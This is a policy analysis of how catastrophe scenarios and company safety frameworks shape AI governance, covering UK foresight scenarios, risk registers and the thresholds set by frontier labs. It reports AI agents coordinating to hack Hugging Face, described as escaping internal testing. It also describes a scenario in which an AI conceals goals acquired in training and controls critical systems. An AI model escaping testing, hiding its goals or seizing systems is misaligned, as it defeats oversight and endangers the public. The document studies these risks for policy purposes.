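# How the choice of catastrophe scenarios shapes AI policy

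## What catastrophe scenarios are and how they reach policy

A catastrophe scenario describes how a disaster could unfold and is not a prediction that it will. Military staffs, flood engineers and health agencies have planned with such scenarios for decades. More recently, governments and AI companies have begun using them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They mostly discuss the worst dangers through three examples: an engineered pandemic, a cyberattack, and the loss of human control over AI systems.

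The choice of scenario may matter a good deal. Officials cannot prepare for everything, and a ministry thinking of a pandemic will tend to buy different equipment and write different laws from one thinking of a power cut. But the choice may also matter very little, if the ministry would have done the same things anyway.

### One disaster described four ways

A catastrophe scenario is an account of how a disaster might come about, told in order and with no number attached. For example, it might describe how a large number of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) break into the control systems of electricity companies and a region loses power. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, doesn't require a narrative. It defines a scenario as a combination of assumptions about a few uncertain features of the world, such as how soon very powerful AI arrives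 and how hard it is to make safe.

A forecast adds a probability and a date. An invented example is "a 5% chance of such a blackout before 2030", which anyone could score afterwards. Many public warnings fall between a scenario and a forecast. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to seize the internet through a network of hijacked machines, and that this ability could be only months away. The warning appears in *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026), an Associated Press roundup published in Claims Journal. His warning has a rough date but no probability, and it concerns what the agents could do rather than what will happen.

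A threat model is a step-by-step account of who or what causes a harm, by what route, and where AI contributes. For the blackout it would have to state whether a person launched the agents or nobody did, how they got in, what they managed that a human crew could not, and which safeguards failed. An engineer can check such an account link by link. (Convergence Analysis keeps the term for routes to existential catastrophe, which is narrower than common usage.)

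People can hold a forecast without a threat model, and this causes much of the frustration in public argument. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a standard formula in risk analysis:

R = H × E × V

Risk is the product of the hazard, the exposure (the value of what is in the hazard's path) and the vulnerability of what is exposed. In extinction warnings the exposure is everybody, but Benthall complains that the hazard is identified only as "AI". The warnings could still be right, but officials can't tell from them what in particular to guard.

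A reasonable worst case, a term from British emergency planning, is a challenging but plausible version of a risk that planners use as a benchmark. For the blackout, it might be "one region without power for five days in January" (again invented). A hospital can use that to work out how much diesel to store. It needs to know the size and length of the outage, but whether AI agents or an ice storm brought down the lines makes little difference.

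### The three headline scenarios

A headline scenario is a catastrophe that a body puts forward as its main example of what could go wrong.

In the engineered pandemic scenario, a person or group uses AI to help make a pathogen and release it. In one version, from a RAND report summarised by the Associated Press, attackers create new pathogens in a laboratory and spread them in several places at once, but humans still plan and carry out the attack. The knowledge involved is also useful in medicine. Anthropic says it blocked a request for help with making a mosquito-borne virus more harmful, research that could have led to better vaccines or to a worse virus.

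In the cyberattack scenario, AI systems find and exploit weaknesses in software faster than defenders can repair them, usually to attack power, water, transport or banking. A smaller real case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents coordinated to hack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. BetaKit's *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?* links the hack to the fears of that autumn.

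Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. It requires no malice. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a powerful AI told to make paper clips turns the Earth into paper clip factories because its goal includes no limit. The same event can serve as an example of loss of control or of a cyberattack. *AISN #78*, an issue of the newsletter published by the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy group, reported the Hugging Face hack as a case of models escaping internal testing.

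These three scenarios are a selection. The Associated Press list also included nuclear war, which RAND judged AI unable to cause "at present" because of the safeguards on command systems. Convergence Analysis cites a well-known scheme by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that sorts AI catastrophes into malicious use, AI races, organisational failures and rogue AI. The pandemic and the cyberattack are examples of malicious use, and loss of control is an example of rogue AI. None of the three is mainly about races between companies or states, or about organisational failure. Yet the three have become close to official. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a new US body, commissioned a report on AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

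### Exploring, planning and persuading

Analysts who want to test a policy write exploratory scenarios, which describe several contrasting futures without saying how likely each one is. Convergence Analysis builds nine futures by combining the economist Anton Korinek's three timelines for artificial general intelligence (business as usual, about 20 years, about 5 years) with Anthropic's three levels of difficulty in making AI safe. A plan that relies on fifteen years of research fails in the three futures where the technology arrives in about five years. Combining the lists can also reverse a judgement about timing. Early arrival looks worse than late arrival when timing is considered alone, but it might be better if safety turns out to be easy.

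This method soon becomes impractical for larger sets. Hua and Belfield's study of EU competition law had 486 possible combinations, and they mostly considered the variables one at a time. Kilian and colleagues had more than 15 million, which they reduced to four named futures by surveying experts and using a computer method. As Convergence Analysis points out, those four futures are only as reliable as the experts' forecasts behind them, and forecasting has a poor record on AI. In one 2019 tournament on AI progress, forecasters on the site Metaculus narrowly beat chance.

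Planning, by contrast, needs a single scenario of fixed size, so that hospitals, grid operators and the treasury all prepare for the same event. The British government has applied both methods to AI.

Campaigners use scenarios to persuade. The usual example of success is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) doubt that AI scenarios can have the same effect, because the film's audience had memories or pictures of bombed cities and nobody has a memory of an AI takeover. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found existential risk the weakest theme in every demographic group, with jobs and children the strongest. The team comes largely from organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, so this was probably not the most convenient result for them. However, a message test measures reactions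 to a text, and is weaker evidence of what people do months later.

Exploratory scenarios cause problems when people use them as forecasts, planning benchmarks or campaign material. A grid of nine futures, read as a forecast, seems to give each a one-in-nine chance, although its makers assigned no probabilities. When the most dramatic future doesn't happen on schedule, critics will call the exercise a failed prediction. Using one of the futures as a planning benchmark is worse, because it was designed to differ from the others and nobody checked that its scale was plausible. A budget fitted to it may also be useless in the other eight. A campaigner who shows the public only one future has an effective story but loses the comparison that made the set valuable.

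### How a scenario gets onto an official's desk

Agenda-setting is political scientists' term for the process by which some problems gain officials' limited attention and others do not. The classic account is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on 247 interviews about health and transport with people in and around the US federal government. Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently. In the first, people notice problems through statistics, crises or complaints. In the second, specialists develop proposals, often for years and often without a particular problem in mind. The third is politics, including elections, public mood and changes of staff. Policy changes when somebody joins the three streams during a brief opening that Kingdon called a policy window. Advocates keep their proposals ready and wait for a problem to attach them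 to.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines how focusing events open a policy window. It defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects an identifiable place or group, and becomes known to the public and to officials at about the same time. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the response depended on both the damage and whether an organised group was ready to use the event. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, and passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

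A catastrophe scenario serves as a substitute for a focusing event by giving officials a disaster to think about before one has happened. This is its great advantage, because waiting for a real disaster could mean serious harm. But a scenario lacks most of the features on Birkland's list. It has no victims and no date, and sceptics can dismiss it. Scenarios are therefore likely to work mainly on specialists and officials who already take them seriously. This is compatible with Trippenbach and colleagues' point that elites and institutions largely decide the policy when the public ranks an issue low.

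Scenarios make their way into practice in four ways. Companies and public institutes use them to design evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Legislators use them to define which harms a law covers. Treasuries and foundations fund work on them, and diplomats write them into summit agendas and declarations.

### Three explanations for a match

Suppose a government publishes a scenario about an AI cyberattack and passes a law on AI and cybersecurity a year later. The scenario may have caused the law, so that without it legislators would have done something else or nothing. Perhaps something else, such as a new model with alarming hacking skills, prompted the scenario writers and the legislators separately. Or perhaps officials already wanted the law and chose the scenario to justify it, which on Kingdon's account is ordinary and need not involve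 bad faith. More than one of these explanations can be partly true.

Dates are the easiest evidence to check, but they are better at ruling explanations out than at establishing them, since a scenario cannot have caused a bill that came before it. If a statute repeats an unusual phrase from a scenario document, somebody involved in the drafting had probably read the document, though they may have borrowed the phrase for a law they would have written anyway. The most informative evidence comes from comparing governments that chose different scenarios. If two such governments faced the same AI models and ended up with different laws, the scenario is more likely to have been a cause. If their laws came out alike, it probably mattered less. Other differences between the countries always complicate these comparisons.

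Dates can rule out a warning as the cause of a policy, as in the US in 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, warned on X that AI could kill everyone. The next day, *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) listed proposals that Congress was already considering, including an AI Guardrails Act, a Stop Rogue AI Act and a permanent ban on superintelligence. The Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to take two models offline in June. These proposals and the June order came before Coxon's post, so it didn't cause them, although it may still affect which bills pass. The post and the policies may share a cause in the release of new models. In May, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* reported that AI safety was becoming more visible in Washington with the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5.

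Dates also help test the suspicion that AI companies invented the catastrophe to sell their products or keep out competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and when he had no job in technology. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. This evidence seems to refute the claim that companies invented the danger. It does less to answer the weaker charge that they choose when to stress a danger they sincerely believe in. Testing that charge would require comparing the timing of their warnings with the timing of their share sales and lobbying.

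### The argument since September 2026

Coxon wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his post passed 115 million views and that he had left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, which makes a financial motive unlikely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Hubinger also said that the company had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligent system aligned with human intentions, according to Fortune (2026). Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that two senior researchers from outside the company, Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, backed the warning.

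Little of this was new. A similar resignation post from OpenAI's Jan Leike drew 6.1 million views in 2024, and one from Anthropic's Mrinank Sharma drew about a million in February 2026. A separate Fortune article (2026) concluded that the reach and the political conditions had changed more than the argument. The episode was also not a focusing event as Birkland defines it. *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classified it as a hazard rather than an incident because no harm had occurred. The Hugging Face hack two months earlier fits Birkland's definition better and may have made the audience more receptive.

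Critics attacked the motives and the framing. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) called extinction a fantasy that distracts from damage AI is already doing. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argued that the industry had been allowed to set the terms of the debate, and that disputing its probabilities missed the point. A weakness that matters more for policy is that Coxon's warning, the year's most widely read about AI, had no threat model. He conceded the difficulty, writing, "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios."

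Still, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival, though they worried much more about people using AI to harm others. The concern has also become partisan. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, compared with 44% of conservatives, a share that has barely changed.

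Estimates of how much this influenced votes in November's midterm elections depend on how pollsters asked the question. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, cite a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, point out that fewer than 0.5% chose AI or data centers when another poll let people name their most important issue freely. Both figures also include data centers, which people can oppose without thinking about extinction.

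Headlines in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* record a US–China dialogue on AI in late September, a White House accord with six AI companies by mid-October and, by 24 November, lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control. American and Chinese leaders had already discussed AI safety in Beijing in May, before Coxon's post.

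## How governments draw up and narrow a set of scenarios

Governments cannot plan for every future their analysts can imagine, so they have to discard most of them, usually in workshops that leave little record. The best-documented case in AI comes from the Government Office for Science, which runs the UK government's work on long-term futures. In 2023 it wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030, and in June 2026 it replaced them with five new ones. It explained its method both times, so outsiders can see roughly what each step removed.

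### From 32 futures to five

The Government Office for Science builds its scenarios from critical uncertainties, which are very important factors whose course nobody knows. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes the first round. Staff grouped 27 smaller uncertainties into five: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. They wrote down two plausible extremes for each, giving 32 possible combinations. They compared every extreme with every other and removed the combinations that seemed incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted on these, and the office took five forward.

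Clustering several factors into one axis loses distinctions between them. In 2023 the effect of AI on jobs was included in the axis "level and distribution of use", so a future in which everybody uses AI and keeps their job got the same score there as one in which everybody uses AI and millions are unemployed.

Because the office used only the two ends of each axis, none of the 32 options described a middling future, and nobody could vote for one. The office admits that the axes were an "unrealistically binary simplification", and it later scored each finished scenario from 1 to 5 to restore the gradations.

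The coherence check can eliminate many combinations with a few judgements because it works on pairs. If the analysts decide that very capable AI cannot go together with open access, they remove every combination containing that pair, which is a quarter of the 32, or eight. Four such judgements can leave exactly 13, depending on which pairs they reject. The methodology chapter lists neither the 19 rejected combinations nor the pairs that ruled them out, so a reader can't tell whether those pairs were impossible or only unfamiliar in 2023.

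The last step in narrowing the scenarios was a vote. In its first report, the office said it wanted scenarios that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting", but in 2026 it described the criterion as "most diverse and informative". The change may be only editorial, but the two words can favour different scenarios. A ministry could learn a lot from a future in which AI mildly disappoints, even though that future is not very interesting.

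### Voting for variety

Voting for diversity produces a different set of futures from voting for likelihood. If three of the 13 futures were nearly identical and together held most of the probability, experts voting for likelihood would pick all three, and a policy that passed all three would in effect have passed one test. Experts voting for diversity would keep one of the three and fill the other places with less likely futures. That set would test a policy harder but wouldn't show what to expect. Diversity also depends on the whole set, so an expert who marks favourites one at a time can't know whether a choice adds variety without knowing what the other experts will choose.

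Open models, which anyone can download and modify, show why it can matter whether scenarios are chosen by likelihood. The five scenarios first appeared in October 2023, in the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI*. On balance, the experts consulted for that paper thought open-source models would not catch up with the leading laboratories. If they had voted on likelihood, they would probably have dropped any scenario in which everyone has very powerful AI. The actual vote kept one, Unpredictable Advanced AI, in which open-source developers release highly capable agents and terrorist groups are using them to develop bioweapons by 2030. By June 2026 the office estimated that open models were around three months behind closed models of equal ability. The experts were right that open developers would stay behind, but a ministry that had planned for a wide gap would have been poorly prepared.

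The vote worked less well for international cooperation. Half of the 32 combinations had high cooperation, but none of the final five scenarios scores above 3 out of 5 for it. The Government Office for Science then reported, as a consistent theme of the scenarios, that problems are harder to manage when countries don't act together. That may well be true, but the exercise could hardly have led to a different conclusion, because the set included no highly cooperative future to compare with the others.

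The office also deliberately left out any scenario that was "largely benign or favourable". The scenarios assume no new action by the UK government, so that officials can add a policy and see what it changes, and most of the experts thought a good outcome would need government action. Leaving out good outcomes seems reasonable for a testing tool, but it makes the set even more misleading for anyone who reads it as a forecast.

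### What changed in 2026

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) uses broadly the same method as in 2023. Labour displacement is now a separate axis, bringing the total to six, and each axis now has a five-point scale, giving 5⁶ = 15,625 possible combinations. The office does not describe a new count or vote. Four of the five scenarios have a recognisable predecessor, so the 2023 vote still determines much of what officials see.

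Annex C of the report pairs each new scenario with the most similar earlier one and explains the main changes. The table below gives the scores on the five axes that both rounds share, with the 2023 score first.

| 2026 scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Capability | Access | Safety, later Security | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 |
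| Open Frontier | AI 'Wild West' | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
| Augmented Growth | None | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 1 → 1 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 1 |

(Annex C gives Slow Burn's new access score as 2. The scenario itself gives 3, and the table follows the scenario.)

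The capability scores are hard to compare because the scale changed. Open Frontier's score falls from 3 to 1, even though its AI systems write nearly all code and outperform experts in cybersecurity. In 2023, the low end of the scale was AI that answers requests under human oversight. By February 2026, according to the evaluation group METR, leading models could complete software tasks of about 12 hours on their own roughly half the time. The low end of the 2023 range was therefore out of date less than halfway to 2030.

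Take-Off changed most. In the new version, the leading AI system has picked up hidden goals during training, conceals them, and controls critical systems by 2030. The Government Office for Science explains that it lowered the safety score from 4 to 1 partly to absorb themes from Unpredictable Advanced AI, which it dropped because the two overlapped. Both featured AI that behaves in ways nobody intended, but anyone could obtain the agents in Unpredictable Advanced AI, while in Take-Off a partnership between the US government and leading companies controls the best systems. As a result, no 2026 scenario combines the highest capability with open access, the combination behind the bioweapons story of 2023. The new narratives mention only "dual-use scientific capabilities" that somebody could misuse. Open Frontier partly fills the gap, since even its slower AI is well beyond that of 2026. Still,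 a team choosing scenarios for diversity should probably have kept one that combined the highest capability with open access.

The office filled the vacant place with Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. In this scenario, AI brings an economic boom, unemployment stays stable, and technical safety improves. It also adds the cooperative future that was missing earlier. But it seems to conflict with the rule against assuming UK policy. Its safety depends on standards agreed by allies, "including the EU and Five Eyes nations". Britain belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so it is hard to see how its government could have helped to set those standards without doing anything new. This seems to support the 2023 experts' view that a good future needs policy.

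The office renamed the "Safety" axis "Security", which it describes as making the title clearer, but the axis now covers more. In 2023 the safety axis was about whether AI systems work as intended, and misuse by criminals and hostile states belonged to the axis on use. The security axis combines the two. A scenario in which AI works as intended but criminals often misuse it could now receive the same score as one in which users obey the law but AI does not work as intended, although the remedies have little in common.

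Policy may have influenced these scenarios more than they influenced policy. The government published a plan for economic growth through AI in January 2025 and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute a month later. The institute then helped write the 2026 scenarios, which have a Security axis and include a growth scenario. The dates fit that explanation but don't prove it, and the office gives other reasons for both changes.

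There is little evidence that the scenarios have changed policy. The office wants officials to test a policy against all five and note where it fails. For example, a hypothetical licence for companies that train the most powerful models might cover nearly everything that matters in Transformation Economy, where two US companies develop the leading systems on which most users rely. It would miss much of the danger in Open Frontier, because businesses and criminals alike run models they have downloaded. According to the foreword, departments across government have used the 2023 set in this way, but it gives no example of a policy that changed. A department could show whether the test changed a policy by publishing a draft from before the test alongside the final version.

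The Government Office for Science acknowledges several other limits. It did not try to estimate how likely the scenarios are, and none of the axes directly covers effects on society such as loneliness or education. The scenarios generally assume that people will use AI more widely as it becomes more capable, although law, cost or distrust could prevent this. The office cautions that METR's figures come from structured software tasks, and that other work is messier.

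The scenarios also cannot serve as benchmarks for planning against catastrophe. They describe worlds in which a catastrophe becomes easier, but even in Take-Off it has not happened by 2030. The outlook to 2040 includes the heading "Devastating harms could manifest" but does not estimate how many people or which services would be affected, or for how long.

### AI in the national risk register

Risk registers are meant to specify the size of each possible event. Officials list what could go wrong by type, choose one version of each event and score it. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It has 95 entries, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst case, place it in a likelihood band (from under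 0.2% to over 25%) and rate its impact from 1 to 5. They look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards but two years ahead for malicious acts, because attackers change their methods faster.

A new entry on water in the UK's National Risk Register shows how detailed the scenarios are. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a scenario in which an attacker gets into a water company's control systems and installs destructive software. The company can no longer monitor or control its network, people die, and recovery could take several months.

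AI itself appears to have no reasonable worst case in the register. The UK government separates acute risks, sudden events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which wear down the economy, security or way of life over years. It classes AI as chronic, along with climate change and antibiotic resistance, and assesses chronic risks using a different method. Officials in charge of an acute risk must still show how AI affects it, for instance by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

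The other method comes from the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science wrote together in 2025. They set aside the usual scoring by probability and impact because it works less well for systemic, ongoing problems. Their entry on AI covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, job losses, cyberattacks and an arms race, and a diagram adds that AI may help someone design a bioweapon. The entry does not mention loss of control. Within about a year, the Government Office for Science had published *Take-Off*, which is almost entirely about loss of control.

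In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Cabinet Office minister, Jarvis, replied without answering directly. He said that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the science and technology department kept a separate AI risk register, which included loss of control. The edition published in July kept AI among the chronic risks. The government has therefore recorded the risk of losing control of AI, but in a separate document from the register it gives to emergency planners and businesses.

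There is a decent case for this arrangement, because an AI entry might duplicate others in the register. Many of the sudden harms AI could cause would arrive as a blackout, an epidemic or a failure of the banks, and the register has entries for events of that kind. The government also prepares for consequences that many risks share, whatever the cause. The argument is weaker for loss of control, which would require some responses that other risks don't. Somebody would have to find the systems, decide whether to shut them down, and keep essential services running without them. Generators and vaccine stocks don't help much with those tasks, and a worst case of fixed size would show who is responsible for them. The present classification improves on most public debate about AI catastrophe by giving accumulative harm (damage from many small events that never becomes a single disaster) a regular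 place in official planning.

### A Chinese list and a Canadian ranking

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, issued by a national cybersecurity standards committee in September 2024, lists dangers without estimating their likelihood or describing how they might unfold. The committee sorted them by whether they arise in the technology itself (models, data and systems) or in its use, and matched them with technical remedies. This format suits a standards body because each item can become a standard. Where an item appears in the list matters a good deal. The first version put AI escaping human control under ethics, alongside discrimination and disruption to the social order, where engineers looking for problems to fix might not have started. A second version, issued in September 2025, added a category for the indirect effects of AI use.

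Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight office, ranked its scenarios. For *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), it asked people inside and outside government to rate 35 possible disruptions of all kinds for likelihood and impact. This is close to the vote on likelihood that the British office avoided. A gradual harm ranked first, a world in which people cannot tell what is true. Two more sudden ones, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and "artificial intelligence runs wild", also reached the top ten.

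The three governments assessed much the same technology within about two years. Their results differ at least partly because their methods did. The British combined axes and voted for variety, the Chinese committee needed items it could regulate, and the Canadians asked what was likely and serious. But the governments also had different purposes and political systems, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of method. The British case is slightly better evidence of that effect, because one government assessed AI by two methods within about a year, with one office involved in both. Loss of control is central to one result and missing from the other.

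### Choices for the official in charge

Most of these differences come from decisions made before anyone drafted a narrative, including whom to invite. The 2023 exercise drew on more than 70 experts from universities, industry and government. In its October paper, the UK government noted that many of those who thought human-level AI was near had a commercial interest in it, and that independent experts generally could not see inside the systems. Companies bring knowledge that officials would lose by leaving them out, but they also bring their commercial interests. A reasonable compromise is to let companies supply evidence about capabilities but not vote.

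The Government Office for Science commissioned a small study of how people reacted to the five scenarios, but only after they had been chosen. Participants put safety first and found risks easier to picture than opportunities. They could comment on the five scenarios but had no chance to say what was missing. Holding such a session before the vote would probably cost no more, but it would take time, and the office was working towards the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The office conceded that it may have missed evidence or perspectives because of the rush.

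Governments should select scenarios for variety when they are testing a policy, and for likelihood and size when they are deciding what equipment to buy. A vote on likelihood will exclude a severe but unlikely catastrophe, and a vote on variety will keep it only if it looks different enough from the other scenarios. An official who wants such a scenario in the set may do better to reserve a place for it in advance. Another easy precaution is to hold separate votes on variety and likelihood, and to publish both results with a warning that such forecasts have a poor record. Readers could then see which of the five scenarios the experts considered far-fetched.

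Publication matters because it lets other people find mistakes. The full 2023 report is dated January 2024, but the office says it came out in April 2025. By then DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released the open model that changed expert opinion about the gap. The office could have listed the 19 rejected combinations on one page, with a line of reasoning for each.

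## How AI companies decide which dangers to track

Several leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that name a few catastrophic dangers and set out what the companies will do as their models come closer to causing them. A tracked danger is one that a company commits to test its models for and guard against. The companies mostly choose these dangers themselves. Legislators in California, New York and the EU built on these choices, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

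### From a danger to a duty

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from a threat model in which a person with basic technical training uses AI to make a known pathogen or poison. It then sets capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger added safeguards or reporting. A model counts as "High" if it gives such a person meaningful help beyond what they could already do without it. It counts as "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen or poison, or if it can run the whole process itself through laboratory equipment.

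OpenAI measures how much a model helps by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. If it compared each model only with the previous one, many small improvements could add up to a great deal of help without any model reaching the threshold.

Before a release, staff run automated tests and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The committee makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides. A model rated High needs safeguards against misuse before the public can use it, and protection against theft while the company is still building it. For a model rated Critical, OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified what safeguards would be good enough.

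If a danger is not on the list, it has no threshold, so no test score for it can delay a release under the framework. A danger's category matters too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, in which the model itself pursues goals nobody intended. A model that was dangerous because of its own goals but poor at hacking could fail to trigger those safeguards.

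Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to release a model if the model was far enough below the thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The July 2026 edition of the policy explains that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this has not happened yet.

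### What the companies track now

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also relies on thresholds, which the company calls critical capability levels. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to show how it complies with Californian and EU rules. The table compares the dangers in all four documents.

| Framework | Weapons | Cyberattack | Manipulation | Loss of control |
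|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological under research only | Yes | No | AI self-improvement; related abilities under research only |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Yes | Yes, but "exploratory" | Yes, partly "exploratory" |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological, with separate thresholds for known and novel weapons | None listed | None listed | Sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research |
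| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Automated machine-learning research; misalignment |

All four companies track biological weapons and some version of humans losing control of AI. They agree less about other dangers. Anthropic appears to have no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although hacking was the first ability for which OpenAI declared a model Critical.

The companies also differ on how large a catastrophe has to be. Under the Preparedness Framework, harm counts as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's legal document includes harms from a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Anthropic gives no general figure and refers to existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

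Even after a company has chosen a danger to track, ease of testing influences which parts of it the company looks for. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research, partly because it finds that field easier to assess. A model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a comparable cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause.

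### Four dangers and five tests

OpenAI is unusually explicit about how a danger gets onto its list. In the 2025 framework, which drew partly on one from Meta, a danger has to meet five criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests of a model's abilities can "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
3. Severe: a plausible threat model leads to harm on the scale of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
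4. Net new: without frontier AI, the tools of about 2021 could not produce the outcome at that scale, at that cost or in the hands of that attacker.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

The framework contains no scores for individual dangers, so the verdicts below are a reading of its wording.

| Danger | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable |
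|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | Yes | Yes, indirectly | Yes | Yes, for novices | Yes |
| Mass persuasion | Yes | Partly | Not by itself | Doubtful | Usually not |
| Job loss | Yes | Partly | Yes, if lost pay counts | Probably | No |
| Slow dependence on AI | Yes | No | Possibly | Probably | Possibly |

A biological attack meets all five criteria. It counts as "net new" even though states built biological weapons long before AI, because the criterion takes account of who the attacker is, and a novice with a working pathogen would be new. Nobody can ethically measure the harm itself, so OpenAI tests indirectly by asking a model for sensitive information about five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release, including how to fix problems in the laboratory.

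Mass persuasion falls short of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a danger mainly on severity, which the company measures in deaths and financial losses. A stolen election would therefore qualify only if it led to deaths or very large losses. Persuasion also fits the speed criterion poorly, because opinions usually shift over months and opponents can respond. An election result, however, is hard to undo.

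Job loss could easily be severe enough. If five million people each lost $60,000 in annual pay, the loss would be $300 billion a year, before counting any gains elsewhere in the economy. But job loss fails the fifth criterion, because the total builds up over time and governments have remedies, such as benefits and retraining. The criterion depends only on whether feasible measures exist, not on whether governments would use them.

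Slow dependence means that people and institutions gradually hand decisions to AI until they can no longer manage without it. It has a fair chance of passing the fifth test, since the people who knew how to do the work may have retired by the time anyone notices. But it fails on measurability, because testing a model before release can't reveal how much an institution such as a hospital depends on AI.

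OpenAI doesn't seem to apply the criteria with equal strictness. It tracks AI self-improvement because this could speed up research beyond OpenAI's ability to oversee new systems. Self-improvement, like persuasion, would cause mass casualties only by leading to some further disaster, yet OpenAI tracks self-improvement and not persuasion. OpenAI also gives a lot of weight to whether a risk can be measured. It expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than the related radiological ones, but moved both to its research list, explaining that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

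The five criteria may soon change. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI said that one of its models might have reached the Critical level for cyber and promised to revise the Preparedness Framework. It confirmed in *Path to Astra* (1 September) that the model had reached that level. OpenAI had written in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the framework before any model did so. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), the company was still working on a framework for its newer practices, which rely on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular training run is safe enough to continue. The August and September plans mostly concern how to guard against dangers and leave open how to choose which ones to track.

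### Persuasion goes out and comes back

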